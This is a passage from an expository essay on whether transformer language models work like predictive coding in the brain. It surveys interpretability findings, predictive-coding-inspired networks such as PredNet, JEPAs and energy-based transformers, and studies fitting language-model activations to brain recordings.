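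A transformer's computation looks much more like amortised than iterative inference. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives conditions under which attention alone would produce an exact Bayesian prediction. The attention weight on each earlier position must equal the probability that it is the relevant source, and each position must supply the right next-token distribution for the case where it is the source. Suppose "cup" is the source with probability 0.7 and would make the probability of "tea" 0.6, while every other source would make it 0.1. A weighted average gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, without using a provisional guess or a prediction error. A trained language model is not guaranteed to meet these conditions, but the small transformers that Agarwal and colleagues trained on secret codes came very close to exact Bayesian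 predictions in a single pass.

Unlike Rao and Ballard's scheme, a transformer's forward pass has no downward connections, so layer 20 never sends anything to layer 19. Attention doesn't change this, because when layer 19 processes a later word, attention gives it only what lower layers produced for earlier words.

A transformer also has no built-in error units. Its "residual stream" is a running total, whereas a residual in predictive coding is what remains after subtracting a prediction. Nor does the network have a procedure for settling. A 32-layer model takes 32 steps, each with its own weights, however hard the text is, and it has no mechanism for checking whether the last step changed anything.

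The network's design also doesn't include a comparison between its prediction and the token that actually comes next. In pretraining, the training program makes that comparison. Backpropagation then carries the correction down from the output, whereas errors in predictive coding travel up from the input. The correction changes the network's weights but not its current activity. Neither the comparison nor the correction happens outside training.

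*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* calls next-token training "a form of predictive coding", but the phrase refers to the training objective. The paper also notes that transformers rely on past tokens in the context, instead of storing the past in a recurrent network as brains are thought to do.

A transformer could still compute an error signal. When it reads existing text, the next token arrives as the input at the next position. Attention can then draw information from the previous position, where the middle layers may already have formed a prediction. The network could learn to compare that prediction with the actual token if doing so helped it predict what follows.

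### Do the layers refine a guess?

One reply is that the layers are the iterations, with depth taking the place of time. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so perhaps each corrects a guess that the previous layers made.

Researchers can check this by reading a provisional prediction from every layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens for this in 2020. It applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, as *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) explains. The remaining layers are skipped. The tuned lens first applies a learned adjustment to each layer, in case early layers encode information differently from late ones.

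Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used the tuned lens to measure prediction error at each layer of OPT-1.3b, a 24-layer model. The error began to fall sharply at layer 17, whereas it should fall fairly steadily with depth if every layer refined the same guess. They concluded that earlier layers mainly build up abstract features of the text and that later layers turn those features into a prediction. The change was more gradual in Pythia, another family of models. Such differences between models are common. In *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), predictions from several language models correlated well with human behaviour on a language task but developed across the layers in very different ways.

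Even steady improvement would not prove error correction. In the food example, three layers could produce the beliefs 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05 by adding 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 times the brightness, without calculating an error. If someone raised the belief to 2 partway through, predictive coding would bring it down to 1.6, then 1.4, then 1.3, while layers that make fixed additions would leave it too high. The lenses show that transformers work in stages, and sometimes that later stages predict better, but they don't show what causes the change.

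### Recurrence through text and through loops

A transformer runs again for each token it writes. Each new token is added to the input, so the top layer's output can influence the lowest layers on the next pass. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model uses these extra passes to work through a problem before answering.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't directly evaluate arbitrarily long arithmetic expressions unless its size grows extremely fast with their length. But a five-layer transformer can evaluate them by writing out the intermediate steps.

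Generating text one token at a time is real iteration, but little information passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. Thousands of numbers at the top are reduced to a choice of one token, which carries at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The steps also don't have to correct anything, since each line of a calculation may just continue from the one before. A reasoning model can find a mistake and revise its answer, but it does this by checking what it has written, whereas predictive coding is supposed to correct errors between every pair of levels all the time.

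Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Some also supply the original input again on every loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that in many of these models, the layers produce different states from one another, but each layer eventually produces the same state on every loop, so the block's output stops changing. Preliminary evidence suggests that this stability matters, because unstable models failed when run for more loops than in training.

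Looped models can therefore reach an equilibrium, which ordinary transformers have no built-in way to do. But an equilibrium does not require error units. The update rule in the food example simplifies to

new μ = 0.5 × old μ + 0.2 × brightness

A loop with these two weights produces exactly the same sequence of beliefs as the predictive coding network, but it never calculates a predicted brightness or an error. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that a looped transformer uses predictive coding. Researchers would have to find the predictions and errors inside it.

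Research so far suggests that looped language models work differently from predictive coding. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found that each loop goes through stages like those an ordinary transformer goes through over its whole depth. This looks more like repeating a full analysis from a better starting point than like levels exchanging predictions and errors.

### Does the network register surprise?

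The evidence for error signals comes from transformers without loops. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) grouped the internal states of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B by the surprisal of the latest token, meaning how unexpected it was, and averaged the states in each group. The averages lay in order of surprisal along a curve, both when the base model read web text and when the post-trained model wrote its own responses, although the two curves pointed in different directions. The internal states therefore contain information about how far off the model's last prediction was.

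They then tested whether the network uses that information. Pushing its internal states towards the high-surprise end of the curve raised the entropy of the next prediction, making the model less certain, while pushing them towards the low-surprise end made it more certain. As a control, they tested the model's uncertainty about the next token, which traced a similar curve. Pushing the post-trained model's states along that curve barely changed its predictions. Being able to read a quantity from a network is therefore not enough to show that the network relies on it. For surprise, the stronger evidence is that pushing the states along its curve changed the predictions.

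The same relationship appeared when they left the internal states alone and just added different tokens to a fixed context. After some rearrangement, their result is approximately

change in entropy = a × (surprisal − previous entropy) + b × previous entropy

The entropy of a prediction is the average surprisal the model should expect, so the bracket is zero when a token is exactly as surprising as expected and positive when it is more surprising. The value of a was similar in all the conditions they tested. For ordinary web text, b was close to zero, so uncertainty changed only when a token was more or less surprising than expected. At the start of a chat response, b was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

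This is the best evidence that a large language model has something like an internal prediction error, but surprisal carries much less information than the errors in predictive coding. In the earlier example, the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.25 and "sugar" 0.125. If the next word is "coffee", the full error is +0.75 for "coffee", −0.5 for "tea" and −0.125 for "sugar", with small negative errors for everything else. Those numbers show how to change the prediction. The surprisal is just 2 bits, as it would be for any other word with a probability of 0.25. The experiments show that the signal affects the next prediction, but not that the network keeps revising a belief until the surprise is explained. Asvin G. and Lindsey say they do not know how the signal alters the model's uncertainty.

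The network might be recalculating from the whole text how unlikely the token was, rather than comparing it with a stored prediction. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) devised a way to distinguish these possibilities using Anthropic's Claude models. He asked a model to read a sentence and give the word that came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

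When Lindsey then inserted a representation of "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's internal states from before the answer, the model became much more likely to say that it had meant the word. Neither inserting an unrelated word nor inserting "bread" after the answer had the same effect. Since the text was the same each time, the model must have been using its earlier internal states. Lindsey infers that some circuit compares what the model produced with what it had been about to produce, but he hasn't located it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

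Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama. They asked the model to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They could reverse its verdict by replacing its stored representation of the question with one from a related question. This worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it is about to give the verdict. In predictive coding, such comparisons run continuously and produce perception.

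The comparison was also separate from the surprise signal. Keeping only the part of the replacement that lay along the surprise and entropy curves did not change the verdict, while the rest of the replacement reproduced the full effect. Llama therefore has a signal that reflects surprise and a way to check an answer against an earlier intention, but there is no evidence that they form one error-correcting system.

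Other work on anomaly detection suggests that such signals can lack content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, inserted concepts into the internal states of large open models and asked the models whether anything seemed unusual. The models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. This is only indirect evidence, because an inserted concept differs from an unexpected word. Still, the error signals in a predictive coding network would need to specify what differed from the prediction, because the network uses that information to correct itself.

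### Gradient steps inside a prompt

Iteration and explicit errors do occur together in one line of research on in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, the general method of reducing an error by small steps. The updates in the food example are also steps of gradient descent.

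Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3, and the task is to fit the rule y = w × x. If w starts at 0, the errors on the two pairs are 2 and 4. Gradient descent multiplies each error by its x and adds the results, giving 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. A step size of 0.1 raises w to 1, so the prediction for 3 is now 3.

Attention can reach the same prediction without storing w. It multiplies the new number, 3, by each earlier x to get the attention weights, 3 and 6. It then multiplies each error by its weight and adds the results, giving 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, which it multiplies by the step size of 0.1 to get 3. The same layer also updates the records of the two pairs to hold the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer uses those errors to raise the prediction to 4.5, and further layers bring it closer to the correct answer of 6. When von Oswald and colleagues trained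 a one-layer transformer of this simplified kind on similar problems, it behaved almost exactly like the version they designed by hand.

This construction contains real error signals, and each layer uses them to improve the prediction and shrink the errors. It differs from hierarchical predictive coding because the errors concern answers supplied in the prompt, and no layer predicts the activity of the layer below. Information also travels only upwards, and each layer makes one correction, so the process ends at the last layer.

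This probably does not explain in-context learning in large language models. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi pointed out in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the supporting experiments trained transformers specifically on such problems and often used simplified attention. They compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model trained on ordinary text, and found that the two behaved differently. For example, changing the order of the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answers, but it does not affect a gradient step, which adds up the errors from all the examples. The clearest case of a transformer repeatedly correcting explicit errors is therefore still a small network fitting straight lines.

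## What happens when predictive coding is built into neural networks?

Researchers have built parts of predictive coding into neural networks, usually one part at a time. Some networks pass prediction errors from layer to layer. Others learn by predicting their own internal representations, and others replace backpropagation with predictive coding's local learning rule. In these networks, researchers can add or remove a mechanism and see what changes, which is hard to do with a trained language model. So far, the mechanisms have brought modest gains on small problems, and none has proved necessary for learning by prediction.

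### Passing errors between layers

*Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016) introduced PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. Each layer has recurrent units, which keep a memory of the video so far and receive input from the layer above. The layer uses these units to predict its own next input. Error units then subtract the prediction from the actual input, with separate units for positive and negative errors. If a layer predicts a brightness of 0.7 and the pixel turns out to be 0.9, the positive unit registers 0.2 and the negative unit 0. The layer above receives only these errors, filtered and compressed, and predicts them in turn.

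Like Rao and Ballard's model, PredNet sends predictions down and errors up. But it makes only one pass in each direction per frame, instead of repeatedly revising its interpretation of that frame to reduce the error. The errors from one frame change its prediction of the next. Lotter and colleagues also trained PredNet with ordinary backpropagation.

PredNet was trained on about 41,000 frames from a camera on a car in Germany and tested on dashboard videos from Los Angeles. Its mean squared error was 0.00313, compared with 0.00795 for repeating the last frame. The more informative comparison is with a control network of the same overall design that passed each layer's activity upwards instead of its prediction errors. The control's mean squared error was 0.00367, so passing prediction errors reduced it by about 15%. Passing prediction errors only from the lowest layer gave 0.00341, about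 half of that improvement.

PredNet's internal states were also useful for other tasks. With 25,000 labelled examples, a simple formula applied to these states estimated a car's steering angle with a mean squared error of 2.14 squared degrees. A network trained for that task on 396,000 examples had an error of about 4, but it received only one frame at a time.

In predictive coding, every level reduces its own errors, but PredNet predicted video frames best when training penalised errors in the lowest layer alone. Penalising all layers equally made its predictions considerably worse, though a small penalty on the upper layers helped with recognising faces.

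Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, tested PredNet on a harder collection of 220,000 short videos of people handling objects. They found that the average error grew from lower layers to higher ones, but it should shrink if each layer explains away part of the signal. They concluded that the lowest layer produced the frames and the other layers acted as one deep network that gave it context. When they fed PredNet's predictions back in as input, it was only copying the last frame after two steps.

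They also attached a classifier to the top layer to identify which of 174 actions a video showed. It was right 28.2% of the time, against 51.38% for the best existing system. Changing the classifier barely affected the score, which suggests that the top layer lacked the information needed to identify the actions more accurately.

Another of PredNet's failures has more to do with its output than with its error units. If a thumb might move up or down, PredNet blurs the region because it can output only one image. Text is easier to predict in this respect because the possible next tokens form a fixed list, so a language model can give "tea" and "coffee" separate probabilities instead of averaging them.

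### Predicting representations instead of data

One way to avoid the problem is to stop predicting pixels. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) point out that an image can contain thousands of bits of information, while identifying which of 1,024 categories it belongs to takes only 10 bits. A network that has to predict every pixel may use most of its capacity on unneeded details.

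In contrastive predictive coding, an encoder turns each piece of data, such as 10 milliseconds of speech, into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network summarises the representations so far as a context. The system then has to pick out the real future representation from a set of N candidates, of which the others come from elsewhere in the data. It gives each candidate a positive score f, based on how well the candidate matches a prediction from the context. The training loss, called InfoNCE, is

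loss = −ln [f(real candidate) / sum of f over all N candidates]

Suppose there are four candidates, and the real one scores 6 while the others score 1, 2 and 1. The system gives the real one a probability of 6/10, so the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. A system that couldn't tell them apart would give each a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39 nats.

This loss is still a surprisal, but of the answer to a multiple-choice question. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the best possible score is proportional to p(future | context) / p(future), which is how much more probable the context makes that future. This ratio alone is not enough to calculate the probability of the future itself. The loss therefore isn't the surprisal of the data, and the identity between next-token loss and free energy does not extend to it.

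It is related to mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing the context lowers the surprisal of the future on average. Van den Oord and colleagues derive the bound

mutual information ≥ ln N − loss

If the average loss in the four-candidate example were 0.51 nats, the context would carry at least 1.39 − 0.51 = 0.88 nats about the future. But the loss can't fall below zero, so with four candidates this lower bound can't exceed 1.39 nats, however much information the context carries. With 128 candidates, the limit is 4.85 nats. Demonstrating 20 nats would take at least 485 million candidates. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that natural images probably exceed the limit in practice. A better estimator wouldn't solve the problem, because McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*,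 proved that any reliable lower bound that makes no assumptions about the data can grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

Mutual information may not be what makes the method work, either. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) used encoders that can't lose any information, so training could not change the true mutual information between the top and bottom halves of a handwritten digit. Training still made the representations more useful for recognising digits. They also built an encoder that kept all the information but made digits harder to recognise than from raw pixels. In other tests, scoring functions that gave tighter bounds on mutual information led to worse representations. The way the network arranges the information seems to be what matters, and this depends heavily on its architecture.

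The results were strong for 2018. On speech, a simple classifier using the learned representations was 64.6% accurate at identifying which of 41 speech sounds was present. The same architecture reached 74.6% when trained directly on labelled sounds and 27.6% when untrained. Accuracy depended heavily on how far ahead the system predicted. Predicting two steps ahead gave 28.5%, hardly better than no training, while predicting twelve gave the 64.6%. Neighbouring slices of sound are so alike that a network learns very little from predicting the next few. Language models learn a great deal from predicting one token ahead, probably because a token of text is much less redundant than a hundredth of a second of sound.

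Contrastive predictive coding shares with predictive coding only the idea that a system can learn about hidden causes by predicting what comes next. It has no error units, downward predictions or settling.

### Is predicting the next representation enough for a world model?

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) drop the wrong candidates. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes how a JEPA encodes a context and a target, such as a later part of a video, and predicts the target's representation from the context's. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual representations, so the network can ignore details like texture and lighting.

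When a system predicts its own representations, the encoder can also make every prediction perfect by turning every input into the same list of numbers, which makes the representation useless. Contrastive learning avoids this because the system has to tell the candidates apart. JEPAs need some other safeguard, such as preventing the loss from changing the encoder through the target, or penalising representations that don't vary enough. A language model doesn't have this problem because its targets are actual tokens, which it can't change.

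Many researchers hope to use JEPAs as world models, which an agent can run forward to see where its actions would lead. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* argues that the usual training objective does not guarantee that JEPAs will work this way. A network trained to minimise the squared distance to the next representation learns to predict the average next state, but a world model has to supply the whole range of possible next states and keep working when its own outputs become its inputs.

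The simplest experiment in the paper uses a number that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, after which a random amount is added. The fitted model had a mean squared error of 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 sixteen steps ahead. A predictor that knew the true value of 0.9 had exactly the same errors, because the random amounts accumulate and no predictor could foresee them. The model is still open to the objection that a low one-step error doesn't show how uncertain the distant future is, and that a model that outputs only averages can't represent that uncertainty.

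One-step prediction does go wrong in other cases. In one example, each state is the square of the previous one plus a random nudge with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Starting from 0, the average next state is 0, and feeding that 0 back in predicts 0 again. The true average after two steps is 1, because the first nudge gets squared and its square averages 1. In another experiment, a point moves round a circle, but the network receives only its horizontal position. A single position doesn't show whether the point is in the upper or lower half of the circle, so it doesn't show whether the point is moving left or right. The error sixteen steps ahead was 0.778 when the network received one position at a time, and 0.056 when it received the last eight.

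These particular objections largely don't apply to language models, because language models output whole distributions instead of averages and can use many earlier tokens. If every next-token distribution were exactly right, the sampled texts would have the right distribution too. Real models' distributions are only approximately right, so this doesn't show that they are good world models. But if they aren't, the cause would be inaccurate predictions rather than the form of the objective.

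The gap appears to matter for planning. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) converted the one-step errors of JEPA world models into physical units to compare them across models, and found that the errors were a poor guide to how well the models planned. Both planning and prediction were much worse in situations that the training data rarely covered. One remedy is to make predictions depend on what the agent does. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) adds the agent's future actions to the context.

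### Predictive coding in place of backpropagation

PredNet, contrastive predictive coding and JEPAs all learn by backpropagation. Other researchers keep predictive coding's local learning rule, in which activity settles before the weights change. Backpropagation is not local, because the correct change to an early weight depends on all the later layers.

We can compare the two methods in a network with a single chain of units. An input of 1 passes through a first weight to a middle unit, then through a second weight to the output. Both weights are 1, so the output is 1, but the target is 3. Backpropagation starts from the output error of 2. It multiplies this error by the middle unit's value of 1 and changes the second weight in proportion to the result, 2. It then carries the error back through the second weight and changes the first weight by the same amount.

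Predictive coding instead fixes the output at 3 and lets the middle value move. This creates two errors, one between the middle value and the 1 that the input predicts, and one between the target and the output that the middle value predicts. The sum of their squares is smallest when the middle value is 2, which makes both errors 1. The first weight changes by its error times the input, which is 1. The second changes by its error times the middle value, which is 2.

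| Method | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 | 2 |
| Predictive coding | 1 | 2 |
| Predictive coding, output variance of 100 (changes × 100) | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| Predictive coding with fixed predictions | 2 | 2 |

The two methods change the weights differently here, but *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) identifies three conditions under which they agree or nearly agree. If the network already predicts the target perfectly, neither method changes anything. If its prediction is close, the changes point in nearly the same direction. With a target of 1.2, for example, backpropagation changes both weights by 0.2, while predictive coding changes them by 0.10 and 0.11. The methods also converge if the network treats the target as very noisy, because fixing the output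 then barely changes the middle value. The table shows this for a variance of 100, with the learning rate raised to compensate.

Exact agreement between predictive coding and backpropagation did not matter much for performance. Whittington and Bogacz trained networks with two hidden layers of 600 units to recognise handwritten digits, and both methods reached an error of 1.7% to 1.8% on new images.

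In *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argued that predictive coding converges to the same weight changes as backpropagation in essentially any network, including ones with branches and multiplications. They tested it on several kinds of network, one of which learned to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare. Its accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a network trained by backpropagation, so predictive coding can train at least a small language model.

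However, the result also requires the predictions to stay frozen at their values from the initial forward pass, as *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) explains. In the chain, this keeps the output error at 2 even as the middle value moves. The middle unit's error then settles at 2 as well, and the weight changes match those of backpropagation exactly.

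Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, argues that freezing the predictions removes what made predictive coding different. He proved that, with a step size of 1, the frozen version produces exact gradients in as many steps as the network has layers. Each error changes only once, in order from the output back to the input. All the other updates are zero, and without them the procedure is backpropagation. He also showed that the precision weights in the hidden layers have no effect on learning in the frozen version, although weighting errors by their reliability is central to predictive processing. Without frozen predictions, predictive coding matched backpropagation's accuracy on handwritten digits but failed to train a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

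Language models learn by backpropagation, but I don't think the equivalence between backpropagation and predictive coding shows that language models use predictive coding.

The argument fails because the equivalence is exact only for the version without free settling. The equivalence also concerns how weights change during training, not how the trained network processes its input.

A network that learned by predictive coding may show no sign of it after training. In these classifiers, the image enters at the top of the hierarchy and the label is at the bottom, so the network predicts labels from images and never predicts the image. When it classifies a new image, the output is not fixed, and the activity settles until every error is zero. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out that one ordinary forward pass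 gives the same answer, so it is possible to switch between the two training methods on the same model. In Rao and Ballard's network, by contrast, errors often remain because the sensory input differs from the network's predictions.

Settling is more useful when a network may have to infer either a likely output from an input or a likely input from an output. Whittington and Bogacz built a small network with the input and the output both at the bottom of the hierarchy. After training, it could do both, though with noisy data it was slightly less accurate in each direction than a method designed for that direction alone.

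### How far has it scaled?

The main obstacle has been the amount of computation required. Millidge and colleagues needed 100 to 200 rounds of settling to converge fully, each requiring about as much computation as a backward pass, and their image network took roughly 100 times as much computation to train as the backpropagation version. In Rosenbaum's tests on CIFAR-10, with a network of 4.6 million weights, the frozen version took 848 seconds with 20 rounds and 300 seconds with the minimum number, while backpropagation took 58 seconds. Millidge and colleagues argue that the method could be much faster on hardware designed for it, because all the layers can update at once. That may well be true of brains, but it helps little on the chips that train language models.

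Deep predictive coding networks were also hard to train, but there has been progress. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) matched backpropagation on small photographs with networks of more than seven layers. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) trained networks of over 100 layers, though only on simple tasks, and described large image collections as an unmet challenge, "let alone" large language models.

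*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) overcame the first of those challenges by training a 10-layer network on full-size ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. The paper used equilibrium propagation instead of predictive coding's usual learning rule. In equilibrium propagation, the network's activity settles, the training procedure nudges its output, and the weights change according to how the settled activity shifts.

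Transformers are harder still, although Millidge and colleagues expected in 2020 that extending their method to them would be "relatively straightforward". This is partly because standard predictive coding assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which suits brightness values but not attention weights or token probabilities, since these must add up to 1. Luca Pinchetti and colleagues replaced that assumption in *Predictive Coding beyond Gaussian Distributions* (2022) and trained small transformer language models that performed comparably to ones trained by backpropagation. Their result shows that the combination can work in small models, but not whether it would work in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

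### Transformers that search for a prediction

Energy-based transformers, described by Alexi Gladstone and colleagues in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), take the opposite approach: they keep backpropagation for learning but bring back something like settling when the model makes a prediction. The network receives a context and a candidate prediction and outputs a single number, the energy, which should be low when the two fit well. The model starts from a random candidate and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the energy.

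As a simplified example, suppose that in some context the learned energy of a candidate y is (y − 4)². Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.25, the candidate moves to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. Unlike an ordinary transformer, the model can take more steps when a prediction is difficult, and the final energy gives some indication of how good the answer is.

An energy-based transformer performs iterative inference, as in the food example, but it adjusts only its candidate output, whereas hierarchical predictive coding uses errors between neighbouring levels to adjust the activity at every level. The transformer calculates each adjustment by backpropagating through the whole network. It has no separate error units, and no layer predicts the one below.

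Gladstone and colleagues found that their models improved up to 35% faster than standard transformers as training scaled up. On language tasks, extra computation during prediction also helped their models more than it helped standard transformers. These results are promising for iterative inference, but the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and training them takes more computation because it has to account for every adjustment step.

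### What language models did without

The systems differ in which parts of predictive coding they keep:

| System | What it predicts | Errors pass between layers | Settles on an answer | Learns by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Ballard's model | Activity one level down | Yes | Yes | Local rule |
| PredNet | Each layer's next input | Yes | No | Backpropagation |
| Contrastive predictive coding | Future representations | No | No | Backpropagation |
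| JEPA | Representation of a target | No | No | Backpropagation |
| Predictive coding classifier | Label of an image | Yes | Needed only in training | Local rule |
| Energy-based transformer | Next token | No | Yes | Backpropagation |
| Ordinary language model | Next token | Not by design | No | Backpropagation |

Ordinary language models share only the most general part of the theory, learning by prediction. They became highly capable without built-in error units, settling or local learning, so none of these is needed to learn a great deal from prediction. This counts against the claim that they succeed because they work like a predictive coding brain.

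The success of language models without the rest of predictive coding is only weak evidence that the missing parts are useless. PredNet predicted video better when it passed prediction errors, and energy-based transformers seem to benefit from refining their predictions. Backpropagation-trained transformers have also received far more money and engineering than any predictive coding network, so the comparison has never been fair. Some of the missing parts solve problems that language models don't have. A brain has to learn through local connections and interpret noisy sensory signals, whereas a language model trains on hardware that handles backpropagation well and receives every token exactly as someone wrote it.

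## Do similarities between language models and brain activity show a shared mechanism?

The similarities found so far do not show a shared mechanism. Researchers can predict part of a person's brain activity from a language model's internal activity when both receive the same text, which is good evidence that the brain and the model represent some of the same information. In the early 2020s, several research groups argued that brains and language models are alike because both are built to predict the next word. Later work found other explanations for most of their evidence.

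### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a formula that predicts brain activity from a description of what a person is hearing or reading. To build one, researchers record people's brains while they follow a story. They usually use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. They then run a language model on the same story and save its activations, the numbers that a layer produces for each word. Finally, they fit a linear formula for each voxel. If a layer had only two activations per word, the formula might be

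predicted response = 0.5 × first activation − 0.2 × second activation

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 activations per word in each layer. Researchers fit only the formula's weights (0.5 and −0.2 here) and leave the language model unchanged. With so many weights, a formula could match almost any recording by chance, so they test it on parts of the story they left out of the fitting. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses to those parts.

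Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) estimated the highest achievable score, called the noise ceiling, from how well other people's recordings predict one person's. Their three datasets had ceilings of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, and they reported each score as a fraction of the dataset's ceiling. A model that reached 100% on the first dataset therefore had a correlation of about 0.32 with the recordings and accounted for about a tenth of their variation.

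### The case for a shared objective

Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on fMRI from ten people reading short passages, fMRI from five people listening to stories, and recordings from electrodes on the brains of five people reading sentences. The largest GPT-2's brain scores were close to 100% of the ceiling on both reading datasets and 32% on the stories. Models that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

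*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) looked for predictions in brain activity before each word was spoken. Nine people with epilepsy, with a total of 1,339 electrodes, listened to a 30-minute podcast. Electrodes can track activity from moment to moment, whereas fMRI typically takes one image every two seconds. An encoding model could use a word's usual meaning to predict part of the brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began to say the word. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, activity before the word matched GPT-2's guess, and activity afterwards matched the word the listener heard.

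In a separate experiment, 50 people tried to guess each of the podcast's 5,113 words from the ten words before it. They were right 28% of the time on average, and they tended to do better on words to which GPT-2 gave a higher probability (r = 0.79).

The largest of these studies was *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023), which used fMRI from 304 people listening to short stories. GPT-2's highest brain score was 0.23, about 60% of the ceiling. The researchers then gave the encoding model information about words the listener had not yet heard. This helped most when the information reached eight words ahead, or about three seconds, and it improved brain scores by 23% on average. Frontal areas benefited from words further ahead than temporal areas did. The researchers concluded that the brain predicts at several timescales, with higher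 areas predicting further ahead.

Caucheteux and colleagues presented this as a difference between brains and language models, because language models learn to predict only the next word. When they trained GPT-2 to also predict a more abstract representation of the eighth word ahead, its fit to activity in frontal and parietal areas improved by a little over 2%.

Together, these studies suggested an argument: models that predict words better also fit brain activity better, so prediction must explain the fit, and the brain must be predicting words too.

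### Prediction or useful features?

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that this reasoning is backwards. If the brain represents something, a model that also represents it should fit brain activity better, other things being equal. But whatever distinguishes the best-fitting models need not be present in the brain. A network that learns to predict words has to learn grammar, topic, word meaning and much else. Those features might explain the fit even if the brain acquired them for a purpose other than prediction.

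To test this, they took 97 representations of language from systems including language models, translation models and programs that label parts of speech. They measured how well each one predicted fMRI recordings of five people listening to about five hours of podcasts. These scores correlated strongly with how well the representations predicted the next word (r = 0.847), as in earlier work. The scores correlated about as strongly with how well each representation could predict the other 96 (r = 0.864), which measures how generally useful its features are.

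Brain scores also correlated at 0.780 with how well a representation could predict the internal states of an English-to-German translation model. By the same reasoning as before, this would mean that the purpose of the listeners' language system is to translate English into German, but none of them spoke fluent German. A common cause is much more plausible, since features useful for one language task tend to be useful for others.

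This also weakens the finding that only next-word prediction was related to brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues compared next-word prediction with performance on particular tasks, such as judging grammar, but a model can score low on one narrow task and still have broadly useful features. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* provides further support. It describes the text by the answers to 35 questions about it, and encoding models built on those answers predicted fMRI well. With some acoustic information added, they also predicted activity at many electrodes in nine podcast listeners.

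Antonello and Huth's second test compared layers of the same model. The last of GPT-2's 12 layers is the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, that layer should explain some brain activity that earlier layers cannot. The ninth layer fitted best, and the twelfth explained nothing extra anywhere in the cortex. Cheng and Antonello found a similar pattern in OPT-1.3b, using 20 hours of fMRI from each of three listeners. The fit to brain activity peaked at layer 17, where the model's prediction error starts to drop, and declined in later layers.

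The layer comparison is weaker evidence against prediction in the brain than it may seem, because a model's last layer has to predict particular tokens, while a brain might predict meanings instead. Antonello and Huth agree this is plausible but want its defenders to say what observation would count against it. They claim only to have shown that encoding models do not currently support predictive coding, not to have refuted it.

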